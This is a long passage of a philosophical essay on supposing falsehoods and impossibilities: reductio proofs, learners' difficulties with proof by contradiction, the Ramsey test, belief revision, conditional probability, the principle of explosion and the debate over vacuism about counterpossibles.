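Heyting later argued that Griss could not even state general laws, because a law such as "For all real numbers a and b, a + b = b + a" concerns numbers that we mostly haven't constructed. P. G. J. Vredenduin answered on Griss's behalf that the law means the equation will hold for any two real numbers once we construct them, and that it would be meaningless only if nobody could construct real numbers. This answer shows that Griss's mathematics is coherent. *Negation in Negationless Intuitionistic Mathematics*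 (2023) traces Griss's rejection of negation to a more basic demand, that someone must actually carry out any mental construction that mathematics relies on. That demand is compatible with the logician David Nelson's "strong" negation, on which we refute a claim by constructing a direct disproof of it.

People who don't share the demand have little reason to give up ordinary suppositions. The demand also has no obvious bearing on Ann, since we can conceive of a woman picking up a $5 bill as clearly as anything else.

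### Assuming something in order to destroy it

In *Problems with reductio proofs*, the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes (2015) separates two difficulties about the opening step of an indirect proof. One is how a thought can have impossible content. Ludwig Wittgenstein claimed in the *Tractatus* that it can't, and many later theories of meaning have trouble explaining how it could. On one popular theory, the content of a proposition is the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) in which it is true. The propositions that √2 is rational and that there is a largest prime number are true in no possible world, so they have the same content, the empty set. The indirect proofs that refute them should then be essentially the same proof.

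Supposing that √2 is rational is plainly different from supposing that there are finitely many primes. The proof against the first is about even numbers, while the proof against the second multiplies primes together and adds 1. This is a problem for the theory that a supposition is just the set of possible worlds where it is true, since neither is true in any possible world. Some philosophers repair the theory by adding impossible worlds, but the problem gives mathematicians no reason to doubt that they have supposed two different things. A student who understands "√4 is rational" can also understand "√2 is rational", since she already knows what "square root" and "rational" mean.

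Dutilh Novaes also finds it awkward that, in an indirect proof, the reasoner supposes a claim in order to show that it is false. Elsewhere, people often reason from a hypothesis because they don't know whether it is true. They also reason from hypotheses they know are false, to see what would have happened, as in "If I had eaten earlier, I wouldn't be hungry now."

*A dialogical conception of indirect proofs* proposes a solution in which someone other than the speaker makes the supposition. A speaker who wants to convince an opponent of A asks whether not-A is the case. If the opponent says yes, the opponent is committed to not-A and the speaker isn't. The speaker then derives something absurd from that commitment. A defence lawyer can argue in the same way. If the prosecution claims that the defendant was at the scene of the crime, the defence can show that the defendant would then have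 had to travel between Paris and London in less than half an hour. On this account, indirect proof feels strange in mathematics because a mathematician working alone plays both parts.

The idea has a precedent in Augustus De Morgan, whom Hodges quotes. In 1836 De Morgan explained that Euclid's form of argument "supposes an opponent", and he rewrote it as a series of things that "you" grant and deny. Hodges calls this a classic example of a contrived explanation and prefers Ibn Sīnā's "if" clauses.

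The dialogue is an attractive account of where indirect proof comes from, and it may help students, but it does less to show that supposing is coherent. Nobody now believes that √2 is rational, so the opponent in that proof is imaginary, and we have to suppose what an imaginary opponent says to work out what the opponent is committed to. One reader of the post also doubted that there was anything awkward about assuming the opposite to see how it works, since people who train for competitions consider their opponents' moves all the time. Dutilh Novaes has a bet with the psychologist David Over about whether people use indirect proof at the pub. She accepts that they attack each other's claims by deriving absurdities from them, but she doubts that anyone there supposes not-A unprompted, refutes it, and concludes A.

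### What people find hard

There is some evidence about how the opening step feels to learners. The mathematics educator Uri Leron wrote in 1985 that an indirect proof begins by declaring that we are about to enter "a false, impossible world", which we then put all our effort into trying to destroy. In a 2008 paper, Samuele Antonini and Maria Alessandra Mariotti discussed interviews with two Italian university students who described something very similar, and Dutilh Novaes quotes both at length.

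Maria, a final-year student of pharmaceutical sciences, was considering a proof that if ab = 0, then a = 0 or b = 0. She supposed that ab = 0 and that neither a nor b is zero, divided by b, and got a = 0. The deduction is correct, but she did not trust it. She no longer knew what was true and what she was only pretending was true, and she wondered whether 0/b is still 0 in "the absurd world". "I cannot tell myself such a lie and believe it too!" she said. Fabio, a final-year physics student, disliked starting from "something that is not", but he was more troubled by the step from the absurdity to the conclusion, which he called "an act of faith".

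Dutilh Novaes acknowledges that two students are a small sample, but specialists generally agree that students find indirect proofs exceptionally difficult and that those who can produce them often remain unconvinced by them. *From Pseudo-Objects in Dynamic Explorations to Proof by Contradiction* (Baccaglini-Frank, Antonini and colleagues, 2018) lists difficulties with forming and interpreting negations and with handling impossible mathematical objects.

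Adults without mathematical training have related problems. In studies of "belief bias", people judge whether a conclusion follows from some premises, and their beliefs affect their answers even when they are told to consider only whether it follows. The argument "all birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid but easy to reject because its conclusion is false. Dutilh Novaes also mentions studies of adults with little or no schooling, who were reluctant to reason at all from premises they knew nothing about. She suggests that reasoning from suppositions may be a skill people have to learn, probably at school.

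This doesn't show that the skill is confused. Adults who refuse to reason from an unfamiliar premise often refuse premises that are possible and may even be true, so impossibility can't be what stops them. Maria said that she could not *believe* the lie, but the proof didn't require her to believe it.

How hard students find an argument also depends on its wording. A commenter on Dutilh Novaes's post rewrote Maria's proof with the same algebra but without any absurd world. Suppose that ab = 0, as can easily happen. Suppose also that b is not zero, which can happen too. Dividing by b gives a = 0. So if b isn't zero, a is, which means one of them is zero. Antonini's *Intuitive acceptance of proof by contradiction* reports a separate set of interviews in which students produced their own arguments that start by assuming a claim is false. They seemed to find these more evident than proofs by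 contradiction. If supposing a falsehood were incoherent, one would expect students to avoid it when left to themselves.

The same commenter told Maria, in effect, that the absurd world has the same rules as the actual one. But her supposition is true in one kind of arithmetic. On a clock face with six hours, numbered 0 to 5, moving the hand three hours twice returns it to 0, so 2 × 3 = 0 although neither 2 nor 3 is zero. There, 0/3 need not be 0, because 0, 2 and 4 all give 0 when multiplied by 3. So Maria had identified the rule that the proof depends on. She may keep it because the theorem is about ordinary numbers, for which the rule holds, and without it she would have had no contradiction.

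## What changes when the supposition is already known to be false?

Maria worried about which facts she could still rely on after supposing something false. Her worry seems more pressing when one of those facts is that the supposition is false. Many people are happy to ask what follows from an unproved conjecture but uneasy about asking what follows from a refuted one. Their unease suggests replying to the critic of indirect proof that supposing P is harmless while we don't know whether P is true, and that trouble starts only when we reason from P while still accepting not-P.

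### Two routes from one supposition

Imagine a machine that tests whether a number is prime, and lights a green lamp if it is and a red lamp if it isn't. Someone enters 8,633. Before doing any arithmetic, we can infer that the green lamp will light if 8,633 is prime and the red one will light if it isn't. Each supposition leads to one lamp. Then we find that 8,633 is 89 times 97. If we now suppose that 8,633 is prime, we can still infer that the green lamp lights, but because we also know that 8,633 isn't prime, we can infer that the red lamp lights too. The supposition leads to both lamps, so we can no longer use it to work out what would happen if 8,633 were prime.

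In general, we start with "if P then Q" and "if not-P then Q′", where Q and Q′ can't both be true. Once we learn not-P, we can derive both Q and Q′ from P, Q directly and Q′ by way of not-P.

This describes the confusion well, but reaching incompatible results from P is the goal of an indirect proof. A reasoner who gets both lamps from P has refuted P, as long as she didn't also assume not-P.

The moment when we found the factors also matters less than the reply implies. Ordinary arithmetic, which we accepted all along, implies that 89 times 97 is 8,633. Someone who knew nothing about 8,633 beforehand could suppose that it is prime, do the multiplication under that supposition, and derive the conclusion about the red lamp. The same derivation was available to us before we found the factors, and we only failed to notice it.

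### The textbook author

If the problem remains when we don't know that the supposition is false, perhaps knowing it isn't what causes the problem. A textbook writer who writes "Suppose that √2 is rational" has known for years that it is irrational, though her students may not know it yet. If knowledge spoiled the supposition, the same proof would work for her students but not for her. It would also stop working for any student who understood it, since he would then know the theorem too.

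Dutilh Novaes finds it awkward to suppose a claim in order to refute it. She uses "reductio" in a narrow sense, for arguments in which the reasoner already knows that the supposed claim is false. A reader of her post imagined two friends who disagree about A and settle the question together by refuting not-A. If one of them later teaches the argument to others, it becomes a reductio in Dutilh Novaes's sense, and the reader wondered whether every reductio might be a retelling of this kind. Knowing beforehand that the claim is false doesn't affect whether the argument is valid.

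The textbook proof works because the author doesn't use the theorem as a premise. If she did, the proof would be much shorter:

1. √2 is irrational. (Premise.)
2. **Supposition:** √2 is rational.
3. **Contradiction:** lines 1 and 2.
4. **Discharge:** √2 is irrational.

This argument is valid and its premise is true. It also passes the test that relevant logicians impose, because the contradiction depends on the supposition. But it is circular and would persuade nobody who doubted the theorem, so here the critic is right to call it trivial. A useful indirect proof has to start from premises that someone could accept without already accepting the conclusion. The proof about √2 does, since people accepted that odd numbers have odd squares long before they had heard of irrational numbers. So does the proof about Ann, although the argument from its three premises to the $10 bill is so short that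 it is easy to feel we assumed the answer.

Which known facts we may use depends on what the reasoning is for. In an indirect proof, we keep premises that conflict with the supposition, because we are looking for the conflict. To work out what would happen if Ann took the $5, we have to avoid the conflict by setting aside some of what we know. We have to drop at least one of the three premises as well as the conclusion that Ann takes the $10, because otherwise we could derive that conclusion again. Setting aside known facts is harder for an agent that has proved what it will do and still has to compare its options.

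### Revising beliefs

In *The Ramsey Test Revisited*, Lindström and Rabinowicz quote a short footnote in which the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey dealt with both open and known-false suppositions. When two people argue about whether q will happen if p does, and both are unsure about p, they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge". But if one of them is certain that p is false, he can understand the question only as one about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses.

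People can reasonably argue about what would follow from a supposition they know is false. In Ramsey's example, a man declines a piece of cake because he thinks it would upset his stomach, and a friend thinks he would have been fine. Both know he didn't eat it, but they still disagree, perhaps about whether the cake was bad or about what bad cake does to people. Reading their claims as material conditionals misses this disagreement, because "if he ate it, he was ill" and "if he ate it, he was not ill" are both true when he didn't eat it.

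In 1968, Robert Stalnaker extended Ramsey's idea to all cases. In his version, we add the antecedent to our beliefs, change whatever else we must to keep them consistent, and then check whether the consequent is true. Under the modern form of the Ramsey test, we should accept "if A then B" exactly when we would accept B after revising our beliefs to include A.

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson worked out a formal theory of such revisions in the 1980s. They represented a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything the sentences entail. If A is consistent with the set, the person can simply add A and its consequences. If the set contains not-A, simply adding A would bring in every sentence whatsoever, by explosion, so she has to remove something first. Gärdenfors proposed several conditions on revising by A, including these:

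- **Success:** the new beliefs include A.
- **Consistency:** if the old beliefs are consistent and A is consistent on its own, so are the new beliefs.
- **Preservation:** if A is consistent with the old beliefs, the person keeps all of them.

If we revise our beliefs about Ann by supposing that she takes the $5, we can conclude that she misread a bill or was modest, as we did when we imagined watching her walk away with it. We could instead give up the belief that she takes only one bill, in which case she broke the rules and left with $15.

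Ann has at least $5 in every case, but the $5 never makes her a millionaire. This partly answers the complaint that conditionals about the action Ann does not take are useless. As material conditionals, "if Ann takes the $5, she has at least $5" and "if Ann takes the $5, she gets a million" were both true. By the Ramsey test, we accept the first and reject the second.

The answer is only partial because logic still doesn't determine which of these revisions to make. Lindström and Rabinowicz have suggested in other papers that a belief state and new information may not determine a unique result, since there can be several reasonable ways to revise the beliefs to fit the information. Graham Priest, in *Some New Thoughts on Conditionals*, compares this with reading fiction. Readers of a story set in Britain around 1900 fill in many facts about Britain at that time that the author never states,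 and they somehow know which facts to bring in. Priest calls the general difficulty the importation problem and thinks that a solution for fiction would also work for conditionals.

### Learning that Ann took the $5

The Ramsey test is about what we would believe if we learned that the antecedent was true, which can differ from what would have happened if it had been true. In a standard example used by Lindström and Rabinowicz, almost everyone accepts "If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, then someone else did", because somebody shot Kennedy. But people who believe that Oswald acted alone reject "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, then someone else would have". The test therefore works for the first sentence but not the second.

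The same thing can happen with Ann. Suppose we are surer of her love of money than of her eyesight. If we learned that she took the $5, we would conclude that she had misread a bill, so we accept "if Ann took the $5, she misread a bill". But suppose she read both bills correctly and took the $10. It doesn't follow that if she had taken the $5, she would have misread a bill, since reaching for a different bill would not have changed what she had already read. Someone choosing between the bills usually wants to know what taking each one would bring about, and she can't learn that directly from the Ramsey test.

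Gärdenfors showed in 1988 that the test conflicts with his three conditions even for conditionals about what we would learn. Lindström and Rabinowicz illustrate his proof with rain in Uppsala and snow in Lund, but three people's beliefs about Ann can illustrate it too. Xavier believes that she knows what the bills are worth, and has no opinion about what she likes. Yolanda believes that Ann takes the larger sum whenever she knows which it is, and has no opinion about whether she knows. Zoe believes everything that either of them believes.

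1. "Ann took only the $5" is consistent with Xavier's beliefs. By Preservation, if he learned it he would still believe that she knew what the bills were worth. So by the Ramsey test he accepts "if Ann took only the $5, she knew what the bills were worth".
2. For the same reason, Yolanda accepts "if Ann took only the $5, she takes the larger sum whenever she knows which it is".
3. Zoe shares all their beliefs, so she accepts both conditionals.
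4. By the Ramsey test, if Zoe learned that Ann took only the $5, she would believe that Ann knew what the bills were worth and that she takes the larger sum whenever she knows.
5. By Success, Zoe would also believe that Ann took only the $5. Her beliefs would then be inconsistent, which Consistency forbids.

One way out is to give up Preservation, which is doubtful if believing something takes less than being certain of it. Lindström and Rabinowicz describe a district attorney who believes that a suspect is guilty and then finds evidence that makes this less likely. The evidence is consistent with the suspect's guilt, but the attorney may reasonably stop believing that the suspect is guilty.

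In Ann's case, the third step looks weaker. Xavier accepts his conditional partly because he has no view about what Ann likes, which is the only reason he would keep his belief in her knowledge. Zoe does have such a view, so she can agree with everything he thinks about Ann and still reject his conditional. If that's right, Zoe can't simply adopt a conditional of this sort from him as one more belief about Ann, because whether we accept it depends on the whole set of premises, including what is missing from it.

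### Dividing by zero

The problem also arises for people who prefer to think in terms of probabilities. They usually define the probability of Q given P by a ratio:

Pr(Q | P) = Pr(P and Q) / Pr(P)

Suppose we are 90% confident that Ann will take the $10. We think there is a 4% chance that she will misread a bill and take the $5, and a 6% chance that she will take the $5 out of modesty. Then the probability that she misread a bill, given that she takes the $5, is 0.04/0.10, or 40%. If we become much more confident in her and cut the two chances to 0.004% and 0.006%, the probability is still 40%. It stays at 40% however small the chances get, as long as they shrink in proportion. But if we become certain that she will take the $10, both chances are zero and the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

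We can't simply keep the 40% when we become certain, because the limit depends on how we approach certainty. If the chance of a misreading had shrunk much faster than the chance of modesty, the ratio would have approached zero instead. When we are almost certain what Ann will do, our probabilities still reflect our opinion about why she might do otherwise, but once we are certain, they no longer do.

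McLoone, Grützner and Stuart (2023), in *Counterpossibles in science*, raise this problem for the theory that our confidence in "if A then B" is the probability of B given A. They mention a convention Stalnaker adopted in 1970, which sets this probability to 1 whenever A is impossible. If we treated Ann's taking the $5 as impossible, the probability that she misread a bill, given that she takes it, would be 1, and so would the probability that she didn't. The two should add up to 1, not 2. We had much the same trouble with the material conditional.

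A better remedy is to take conditional probabilities as primitive, which means that we start with them instead of defining them by the ratio. We then require that

Pr(P and Q) = Pr(P) × Pr(Q | P)

When Pr(P) is above zero, the equation Pr(P and Q) = Pr(P) × Pr(Q | P) gives the same answer as before. When Pr(P) is zero, it becomes 0 = 0 × Pr(Q | P), which is true whatever the value of Pr(Q | P). Sometimes the right value is still obvious. If we pick a point at random along a metre ruler, the probability of hitting exactly 50 cm is zero, but given that we hit it, the probability that the point is below 75 cm is one.

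The equation gives no reason to choose 40% over 4% for Ann. McLoone and colleagues note that treating conditional probability as primitive leaves open how anyone arrives at a value. We would have to rely on our judgment of her eyesight and modesty, as we did when deciding which belief to give up. It is much less clear what we could rely on if the supposition were that √2 is rational, and this is part of the dispute over whether all conditionals with impossible antecedents are true.

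Certainty is also hard to undo. Under the standard rule for learning from evidence, our new probability for Q after learning P is our old probability for Q given P. Anything with probability 1 therefore keeps it whatever we learn, as long as what we learn had a nonzero probability. If we were certain that Ann would take the $10 and then see her take the $5, the rule doesn't define our new probabilities, which is a good reason not to assign probability zero to something we might see.

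### Inconsistent beliefs

When we suppose a contradiction, we get rid of it by discharging the supposition. People also hold contradictory beliefs, which they can't get rid of in this way. Pinder (2017), in *A normative argument against explosion*, imagines Sandy, who has double-booked herself without realising it and believes both that she is going to the theatre on Monday night and that she isn't. By explosion, her beliefs entail that Sveinn Björnsson was President of Iceland, which is true, and also that he wasn't. Sandy knows nothing about Icelandic presidents and has no interest in them.

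Some logicians see this as an argument against explosion. Steinberger (2016) sets it out in *Explosion and the normativity of logic* before criticising it. The argument is that people sometimes have inconsistent beliefs, but they may not believe whatever they please, so explosion can't be a law of logic. This requires a principle that connects what our beliefs entail with what we should believe. An obvious candidate is that we ought to believe everything our beliefs entail.

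Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, had already given good reasons to reject that principle. He distinguished reasoning, or changing one's view, from proof. Logical rules have no exceptions, but they aren't about belief. Someone who sees that her beliefs entail something absurd should give up one of them. Even a true consequence may not be worth believing, because the mind is finite and filling it with trivialities would be a waste.

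Harman also denied that we must always remove an inconsistency once we find it. If we can't see a good way to fix it, we may sometimes have to live with it and try to isolate it. He thought most people should treat paradoxes this way. A sensible person also believes that at least one of her beliefs is false, which means they can't all be true.

Steinberger examined a series of weaker principles and concluded that each is either implausibly strong or too weak to count against explosion. Pinder defends one of them, which says that we have *some* reason to believe whatever our beliefs entail, though other reasons may outweigh that one. Steinberger objected that this principle never requires anyone to fix an inconsistency. Pinder answers that we can add a second principle, which says that we also have some reason not to believe the negation of anything our beliefs entail.

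If Pinder's principle and explosion are both correct, Sandy has some reason to believe that Björnsson was President. Pinder argues that she has none, because any reason she got from her double booking would come with an equally good reason to believe the opposite. He finds it more natural to say that neither reason exists than that the two cancel out, since a pair of reasons that always cancels adds nothing to our understanding of Sandy, can't affect what she should think or do, and would surprise her. So either the principle or explosion is wrong, and Pinder suggests that it may be explosion. He offers this as a strategy for opponents of explosion, not as a proof that they are right.

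In *Explosion and Reasoning*, Sgaravatti (2025) replies that Pinder's principle is more doubtful than it looks. The principle combines the claim that merely believing something gives us a reason to go on believing it with the claim that our reasons extend to everything our beliefs entail, whether or not we have noticed the entailment. Philosophers have defended each claim, but Sgaravatti knows of nobody who has explicitly defended both.

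He argues that even if we accept the principle, the reasons it gives Sandy are "inert" because she can't use them. To infer something about Björnsson from her double booking, she would have to respond to the form of the argument, and so be at least dimly aware that she was exploiting a contradiction. She could then see that the same steps would lead just as easily to the opposite conclusion, and that the theatre has nothing to do with Iceland. A belief formed this way would be irrational and could be true only by luck.

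Sgaravatti allows an exception for someone who uses an inconsistency in a long argument without noticing it. Gottlob Frege believed the axioms of his own system until Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from one of them, and his belief was not irrational. If Frege had unwittingly used that contradiction to prove a theorem, it would not be absurd to say that he had a reason to believe the theorem.

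Sgaravatti agrees with Pinder that it is awkward to posit reasons that nobody can use. But he replies that Pinder's principle already implies such reasons, even without explosion. Our beliefs presumably entail some propositions too complicated for any human to understand, and on Pinder's principle we have reasons to believe those too. This seems a fair reply, since anyone who objects to useless reasons should doubt the principle before doubting explosion.

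Caret's *In Pursuit of the Non-Trivial* (2019) defends a different argument, based on how scientists behave. Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom is a common example of an inconsistent theory, yet physicists who used it did not infer whatever they liked about electrons. Caret thinks a logic without explosion may be the best explanation of this restraint. Sgaravatti's simpler explanation is that people generally avoid wildly unreliable ways of forming beliefs. He adds that rejecting explosion might not be enough to explain the restraint. Most paraconsistent logicians still use classical logic in areas where they see no inconsistency, so someone who contradicts herself by mistake in such an area would still have beliefs that entail everything.

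Sgaravatti would drop Pinder's principle. He suggests that a defender of explosion could replace it with the narrower principle that we have some reason to believe whatever follows from any *consistent* part of our beliefs. Sandy's beliefs that she is going to the theatre and that she isn't would then never together count as a reason to believe anything about Iceland.

Alan Turing noticed a problem in a discussion with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had proposed that we simply draw no conclusions from a contradiction. Turing replied that one could still reach any conclusion without going through the contradiction. Suppose Sandy infers from "I am going to the theatre" that either she is going or Björnsson was President. A week later, she has forgotten where she got this belief. She combines it with "I am not going to the theatre" and concludes that Björnsson was President. The two beliefs are consistent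 with each other, so even the narrower principle gives her a reason for her conclusion. To block it, she would have to remember that the "or" belief was based entirely on her plan to go to the theatre. Harman's point about clutter makes the mistake unlikely, since Sandy has no reason to store such a belief.

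## Are all conditionals with impossible antecedents true?

The Ramsey test doesn't directly show what Ann would get by taking each bill. To talk about that, we normally use counterfactuals, which are conditionals about what would be the case if something were so, such as "If Ann had taken the $5, she would have had $5." Unlike a material conditional, a counterfactual with a false antecedent can be false. On the standard theory, however, a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is always true.

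Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) developed that theory. Slightly simplified, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if B is true at all the closest possible worlds where A is true. The closest worlds are those most similar to the actual world in the respects that matter in the conversation. At the closest worlds where Ann takes the $5, the bill is still worth $5 and nobody hands her a fortune. So "if she had taken the $5, she would have had $5" is true, and "if she had taken the $5, she would have become a millionaire" is false. Our three premises about Ann rule out her taking the $5, but the theory only requires that there be possible worlds where she takes it.

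There are no possible worlds where √2 is rational. Any B is therefore true at "all" of them, since there are none where it is false. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles*, a survey of the debate, compares this to saying that all the zebras in an office are wearing pants when the office contains no zebras. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible, and the view that every counterpossible is true vacuism. Lewis thought one might accept this with a shrug: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" Stalnaker got the same result by adding a single "absurd world" where every sentence is true.

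"Impossible" here means that something could not have been the case, not just that we know it isn't. We know for certain that thinking has occurred, but a lifeless universe is possible, so vacuists can agree that "if thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished" is false.

### Vacuism is not explosion

Vacuism resembles the principle of explosion, but it is a claim about when counterpossibles are true, not about what follows from a contradiction. Many counterpossibles have antecedents that are impossible but not logically contradictory. For example, most philosophers think that water is necessarily H₂O and so could not be hydrogen peroxide. Vacuists therefore accept "if water were hydrogen peroxide, Queen Boudica would have stood twenty feet tall", although no rule of logic derives the second part from the first.

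One can also accept explosion and reject vacuism. Deriving vacuism from explosion requires a further principle, that if A necessarily entails B, then B would be true if A were true. Vacuists accept this principle for every A, whereas their opponents reject it when A is impossible.

Vacuism also doesn't let anyone prove whatever they like. Fermat's Last Theorem is a necessary truth, so vacuists hold that "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true. But Andrew Wiles couldn't have shortened his proof of the theorem by citing this conditional and noting that 2 + 2 is not 5. Timothy Williamson (2017) explains in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* that a step in a proof has to be more than true. It must be, for example, an axiom or something already proved, and nobody could have proved this conditional without first proving the theorem.

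### Williamson's case

Williamson is the leading defender of vacuism. His main argument assumes that the truth of "if A were the case, B would be" depends only on which possible worlds A is true in, and which of those B is also true in. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so nothing can make one counterpossible true and another false. And "if A were the case, A would be the case" is surely true, so all counterpossibles are true.

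An opponent can deny the opening assumption by appealing to impossible worlds. Williamson thinks this gives up a simple and powerful theory to accommodate a few odd cases. He also finds it hard to believe that "if" works in a radically different way on the rare occasions when its antecedent is impossible.

The odd cases are quite persuasive, though. In an example Daniel Nolan published in 1997, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes secretly squares the circle, which means using only a ruler and compass to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. This is impossible. It seems plainly false that if Hobbes had done it, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared, and plainly true that they wouldn't have.

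In another of Nolan's examples, a teacher asks Ben what 5 + 7 is and he answers 11. "If 5 + 7 were 13, Ben would have got the sum right" seems false, and "if 5 + 7 were 13, Ben would have got the sum wrong" seems true. Williamson replied in 2007 that such examples "tend to fall apart when thought through". If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more subtractions of 1, 0 would be 1. Ben gave 0 right answers, so he would have given 1. A shorter argument reaches the same conclusion. Since 5 + 7 is 12, 12 would be 13. Subtracting 1 from each shows that 11 would be 12. So 11 would be 13, and Ben's answer would have been right.

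Williamson thinks we miss this because we rely on a heuristic that usually works. To judge "if A were the case, B would be", we suppose A and then judge B. So once we accept "if A were the case, B would be", we reject "if A were the case, B would not be". This is safe when A is possible, because then the two can't both be true. When A is impossible, both are true, and we wrongly reject one.

Which of these conditionals we reject can depend on which argument we notice first. Most people will reject "if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too", because consecutive numbers are never both multiples of 3. But 288 is a multiple of 3, so if 289 were one too, their difference, 1, would also be a multiple of 3, and so would every whole number, including 290.

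### Impossible worlds

In *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, Berto, French and colleagues (2017) defend the ordinary view that some counterpossibles are true and others false. In their theory, "and", "or" and "not" behave classically at possible worlds. At an impossible world, each sentence has a truth value that doesn't depend on the values of other sentences. For each antecedent A, a relation picks out the worlds that are like the starting world except that A is true. "If A were the case, B would be" is true if B is true at every world picked out.

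Two impossible worlds are enough to model the example about Ben.

| | Actual world | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 7 = 13 | false | true | true |
| Ben answered 11 | true | true | true |
| 0 = 1 | false | false | true |
| Ben got the sum right | false | false | true |
| Ben got the sum wrong | true | true | true |

If the relation picks out only World 1, then "if 5 + 7 were 13, Ben would have got the sum wrong" is true and "if 5 + 7 were 13, Ben would have got the sum right" is false. If it picks out only World 2, both conditionals are true.

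Explosion is still valid in this system, because an argument is valid if it never leads from truth to falsehood at a possible world, and no contradiction is true at any possible world. The authors also favour a rule that if A is possible, the relation picks out only possible worlds. With that rule, impossible worlds make no difference to the conditionals about Ann.

They answer Williamson's argument about Ben by saying that context determines which worlds the relation picks out. To conclude that Ben would have been wrong, we need only hold fixed that the teacher asked for 5 + 7, that Ben said 11, and that 11 is not 13. Williamson's argument also requires us to hold fixed the rules for subtracting 1 from both sides of an equation. In ordinary conversation we have no reason to do this, since a person who supposes that 5 + 7 is 13 is already supposing that addition works differently.

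This is a reasonable description of how people understand the sentence, but the theory gives no reason to prefer World 1 to World 2. We chose World 1 because we already thought that Ben would have been wrong. Williamson objects that anyone can avoid the conclusion of a valid argument by saying that the context has changed, so the appeal to context needs independent support. But ordinary counterfactuals do depend somewhat on context. In a standard example, if Julius Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, he might have used catapults or nuclear weapons, depending on what we hold fixed.

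Berto and colleagues also dispute the heuristic, objecting that the only evidence for it is the judgments Williamson wants to explain away. This is too harsh, because Williamson cites psychological studies in which people treat ordinary conditionals with opposite consequents as inconsistent. The counterexamples from Berto and colleagues are stronger. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining" both seem true. If we replace the consequents with "it would be Tuesday" and "it would not be Tuesday", both seem false. Someone who followed the heuristic should never accept both conditionals in a pair, and the heuristic gives no reason to reject both.

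Williamson had discussed a pair like the first one, and he allows that we can override the heuristic when we reflect. Kocurek comments that this makes it hard to see what could count as evidence against it. The heuristic also doesn't explain why many philosophers still reject the conditional about Hobbes and the children when they know that nobody can square the circle.

A drawback of using impossible worlds is that we have to restrict a common rule of inference. If B entails C, we would normally infer "if A were the case, C would be" from "if A were the case, B would be". Berto and colleagues allow this only when A is possible. They think the restriction is right, because without it we would have to accept that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining.

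Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, try to lessen this problem by separating two kinds of impossibility. Gold can't have atomic number 50, since it is by nature the element with atomic number 79, but supposing that it does isn't contradictory. They evaluate this supposition at worlds where classical logic still holds, so we can reason about such gold in the usual way. Only suppositions that violate logic itself lead to worlds without logical rules.

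The two sides also disagree about less than it may seem. Someone who rejects vacuism can define a new conditional, "either A is impossible, or B would be the case if A were", which is true whenever A is impossible. The two sides disagree about whether the English "if…would" already means this.

### Why both sides appeal to indirect proof

Williamson thinks his best evidence comes from mathematics. One example is the proof that there is no largest prime number. Let p! be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to p.

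1. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, because dividing it by any number from 2 to p leaves a remainder of 1.
2. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would not be prime, because it is larger than p.
3. So if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be both prime and not prime.
4. So p is not the largest prime.

The first three lines are counterpossibles, and they need to be true. Williamson argues that his opponents can't guarantee this, because they allow worlds where p is the largest prime but the usual consequences don't follow. He adds that mathematicians accept lines 1 and 2 together, so they must be able to override the heuristic.

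Berto and colleagues have two answers. One is that these lines aren't really counterfactuals, and "if p were the largest prime, B would be the case" is just a way of saying that B follows from the supposition. The other is that they are counterfactuals, and are true because we hold the facts about addition and multiplication fixed during a proof. The final step is also valid in their system. If p really were the largest prime, the actual world would be among the worlds picked out, so p! + 1 would actually be both prime and not prime. Since it isn't both, p isn't the largest prime.

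I would restrict the second answer to contexts that don't hold all of arithmetic and classical logic fixed. A context that did would make every consequent true, because the supposition contradicts arithmetic. To avoid agreeing with the vacuist about such contexts, Berto and colleagues must hold enough fixed for lines 1 to 3 without also allowing the step from line 3 to "Boudica stood twenty feet tall". Their impossible worlds permit this, but mathematicians don't normally decide where to stop drawing consequences.

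Opponents of vacuism also appeal to indirect proof. If every counterpossible is true, then "if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be 17" is as true as line 1, but a student who wrote it in an exam would lose marks. To follow the proof, we have to tell good consequences of the supposition from bad ones, and vacuism appears to remove the difference.

Neither appeal settles the dispute. Williamson's shows that the conditionals used in a proof must be true, which both sides can accommodate, but not that every conditional with an impossible antecedent is true. His opponents are right that we need to tell good steps from bad ones, but a step may be bad because nobody has justified it, even if it is true. In Frege's version of indirect proof, for example, every line was bound to be true, but he still had to justify each one.

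Dickson (2022), in *Against Vacuism*, suggests that the two sides use the same form of words for different purposes. In an indirect proof, we use the conditional to show that its antecedent is false. At other times, we take the antecedent for granted and explore what would then be the case. Dickson thinks vacuism might be right about the first use but is wrong about the second.

Peter Tan's examples from science, which Dickson discusses, include both uses. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom implies that an electron in its lowest energy state has a positive angular momentum. Experiments show that it is zero, so the theory is false. Because the theory is also inconsistent, "if Bohr's theory had been true, we would have observed the positive value" is a counterpossible. Dickson says that physicists would accept it and reject the opposite conditional, that we would not have observed that value.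 But the refutation needs only the first conditional to be true, so it also works under vacuism.

The other example is harder for a vacuist. Diamond conducts electricity poorly because its covalent bonds leave no electrons free to carry a current. Tan expresses this by saying that if diamond had not been covalently bonded, it would have been a better conductor. He argues that the antecedent is impossible, since nothing with different bonds would be diamond. Nobody is trying to refute the antecedent here, and the conditional hardly explains anything if it is equally true that diamond would have been a worse conductor. A vacuist could reply that the real explanation is the general fact about free electrons, which we can state without a counterpossible.

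### What biologists say

McLoone and colleagues tested how scientists judge such sentences. They used the logistic equation, which describes how a population grows in a habitat that can support only a limited number of animals:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

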